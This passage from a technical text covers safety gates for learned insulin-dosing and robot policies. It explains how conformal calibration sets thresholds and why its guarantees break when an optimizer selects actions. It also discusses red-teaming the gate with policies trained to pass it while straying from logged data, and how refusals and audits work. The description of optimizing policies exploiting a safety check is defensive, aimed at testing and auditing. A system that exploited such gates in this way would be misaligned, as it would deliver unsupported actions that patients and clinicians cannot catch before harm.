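A gate that scores actions needs a threshold, which the designer can set using held-out rows of the log. The designer freezes the estimator, scores $n$ held-out actions and uses the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. Suppose a new row is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of the $n+1$ rows is equally likely. If no scores tie, the gate rejects the new row with probability $k/(n+1)$. With 999 held-out rows and $k = 50$, the false-rejection rate is 5%, however inaccurate the estimator. Rows from one patient resemble each other, so the designer should hold out whole patients.

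The 5% is an average over the log. The second insulin protocol supplies 1% of the doses, so a gate could reject all of those and about 4% of the others and still average 5%.

A 5% false-rejection rate on logged data also doesn't measure how often the gate accepts unsupported actions, because the calculation includes none. A gate that ignored the dose and rejected 5% of all proposals at random would have the same false-rejection rate as a good gate, but would accept 95% of unsupported doses. In the DOSER experiments, a threshold that rejected 1% of logged robot actions accepted 42% of mildly altered ones.

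Calibration also can't show when the threshold should be higher. In the earlier example, the estimator puts a false island of density 0.5 around a dose of 4.0. A threshold just above 0.5 would remove the island but also reject about 10% of logged doses. That might be worthwhile, but no held-out dose falls on the island, so the calibration scores give no reason to raise the threshold.

### Why conformal guarantees fail for optimized actions

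Conformal prediction extends this ranking argument to predicted outcomes. It uses a model's past errors to build an interval that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%, regardless of the model. A hospital might accept a dose only if the interval for the next glucose reading stays within a safe range. But the standard guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with the logged ones, and selecting actions with an optimizer violates that requirement.

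Suppose 100 doses all have the same true outcome, and the model's prediction errors are independent and Gaussian. A policy that takes the dose with the best prediction selects the largest favorable error. An interval that covers the true outcome for 90% of randomly chosen doses would then miss it for the selected dose more than 99% of the time.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this situation feedback covariate shift. The training data determine the model, and the model determines which inputs the designer tries next, while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. Their correction gives each data point a weight based on the likelihood ratio

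$$v(x) = \frac{\tilde p(x)}{p(x)}$$

where $p$ is the distribution of training inputs and $\tilde p$ is the distribution from which the optimizer draws its choice. Different training data would have led to a different $\tilde p$, so the full method recalculates the ratio for each data point as if that point had been the test case. A simpler version splits the data, trains the model on one part and calibrates on the other. Once the model is fixed, the calibration data and the new choice are independent, and one ratio function is enough.

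The guarantee holds for any prediction model and any amount of data, provided that the optimizer never chooses inputs that had zero probability in training. At logged states, the ratio for an action is $\pi(a|s)/\pi_\beta(a|s)$, so the correction assumes exactly what the gate is supposed to check, that the policy stays within the support. With continuous actions, the policy would also need some randomness, because a deterministic policy puts all of its probability on a single value and so violates the condition even at well-supported doses.

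When the true ratio is available, the correction behaves sensibly. Suppose a hospital calibrates 90% intervals on 1,000 rows whose ratios add up to about 1,000. If the chosen dose has a ratio above about 111, it carries more than 10% of the total weight and the interval becomes unlimited, which amounts to a refusal for lack of evidence.

If the ratio is estimated, the correction can fail in the same place as the gate. Suppose the policy spreads its doses evenly between 3.99 and 4.01, on the false island. Its density there is 50 and the estimated behavior density is 0.5, so the ratio appears to be 100 and the interval stays finite. The true ratio is about $10^{50}$. Fannjiang and colleagues largely avoid this problem in protein design, where engineers choose how to generate new sequences and often know how the training sequences arose. But a hospital that learns from clinicians' decisions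 does not know $\pi_\beta$.

The correction also needs measured outcomes, and the log contains the next glucose reading but not the long-run return of a policy that nobody has run. The 90% coverage is an average over possible logs and choices, so coverage for a particular accepted dose could be much lower.

### Testing the gate against an optimizer

The protein experiments are a good model for testing a gate. Fannjiang and colleagues used a collection of 8,192 protein variants with measured brightness. They trained a model on 96 to 384 of them, then sampled new designs with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\hat\mu(x)}$, where $\hat\mu(x)$ is the predicted brightness. They increased the optimization pressure by raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 6. Because every variant had been measured, they could compare each design's interval with a real measurement at every level of pressure.

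To test a density gate this way, a designer freezes the estimator and the threshold, then trains several policies against the gate at increasing optimization pressure. A method that samples candidates could take the best of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Gradient training could use more steps, more starting points or a weaker penalty. The highest pressure should exceed what the deployed system will use, since a gate that works with 100 candidates may fail with 1,000.

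It also helps to train one policy to move as far as possible from the logged actions while still passing the gate. This can expose false acceptances whether or not the current Q-function favors them. The ordinary policies show how often these errors affect the actions they choose.

The designer then collects accepted actions from each policy, both at held-out logged states and at states the policy reaches when it runs. The designer must judge whether the log supports each action without relying on the estimator. The main result is the share of accepted actions that are unsupported at each level of pressure, reported with the share of proposals that the gate rejected. If the unsupported share rises with pressure, the search is finding actions that the gate wrongly accepts.

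Showing that the gate rarely accepts unsupported actions takes a large sample. If 300 independent accepted actions include no unsupported ones, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%, or nearly five unsupported doses a day for one insulin patient. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 accepted actions, again with none unsupported. Actions from one policy can share the same error, so the sample should include actions from many separately trained policies. If the designer changes the gate after seeing the results, the old policies no longer provide a fair test, and new ones must be trained against the new gate.

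### What each judge can miss

An artificial log generated by a known behavior policy gives the clearest labels for whether a dose is supported. An engineer could write two insulin protocols, generate doses from them, fit the gate and then calculate the true density of every dose it accepts. Counting the logged doses near each accepted dose would also identify doses that have adequate density but too little data. A gate that works on two simple protocols may still fail on real clinicians' decisions, which may depend on information missing from the record.

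A simulator can follow a policy to states absent from the log, but its outcomes don't show whether the log supports a dose, since an unsupported dose may turn out well and a supported one badly. A simulator fitted to past data, like the heart-pump simulator, may also fail in the same cases as the gate. The errors of a simulator based on physiology are more independent of the gate's, but it can still leave out illness, exercise or a failing sensor.

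Expert reviewers can recognize a dose that no colleague would give in a particular situation, but they can't readily judge a robot's joint torques. They may also accept a plausible dose that the log contains no evidence about, so they need to see the nearest logged cases. Mixing real logged actions into the review, without identifying them, helps measure the reviewers' errors. If they call 10% of logged doses unsupported, a similar rate for the policy's doses isn't evidence against the gate.

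It makes sense to test first on known behavior, where failures are easy to find and interpret, and then on the real problem with a simulator and expert review. Passing only the first stage would show that the method can work, but not that it works on the hospital's log.

### After a refusal

When the gate refuses an action, the system can take a fallback action instead. For the insulin pump, this could be the dose from the original PID controller, which would have to keep tracking glucose's accumulated deviation from its target while the learned policy sets the doses. The behavior model's most likely dose is a worse fallback because, at an unlogged state, it is also an extrapolation.

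Another response is to stop. A robot arm can often stop safely, but a walking robot may fall. Suspending an insulin pump protects against low glucose for a while, but the patient's glucose will eventually rise. Stopping is therefore also an action, and the log may have no evidence about its consequences either.

Asking a person adds information that the log lacks, but it takes time and attention. With a decision every three minutes, a 5% false-rejection rate produces 24 needless requests a day for each patient. The pump needs a default dose while it waits for each answer. Clinicians who get too many needless requests may start approving them automatically, or ask for a lower threshold, which would admit more unsupported doses. Unlike the pessimistic imitator, a frozen gate can't reduce its requests by learning from the answers.

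The gate's response also changes what happens next, so the policy's training should include it. A policy trained as if its doses were always given may favor a plan that depends on a dose the gate will refuse. Alternating between the policy and the fallback can also lead to states that neither would have reached alone.

None of these responses protects against a false acceptance, because a falsely accepted action never triggers one. If the gate wrongly accepts a dose, the pump delivers it and the system logs it as an ordinary approval. Requests for help may become rarer as the policy gets better at exploiting the gate, so a low refusal rate does not show that the policy stays within the data.

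Catching false acceptances requires checking actions that pass. A hospital could send a random 1% of accepted doses to a clinician, whatever their scores, or about five a day per patient. If 2% of accepted doses were unsupported, the clinician would see an unsupported dose roughly every ten days for a single patient, or about ten a day across 100 patients. However, the clinician would review each dose only after the pump had delivered it. A fixed maximum dose, set by clinicians and enforced separately from the estimator, can block the most dangerous doses before delivery, but not a moderate dose that is wrong for the patient's current state.
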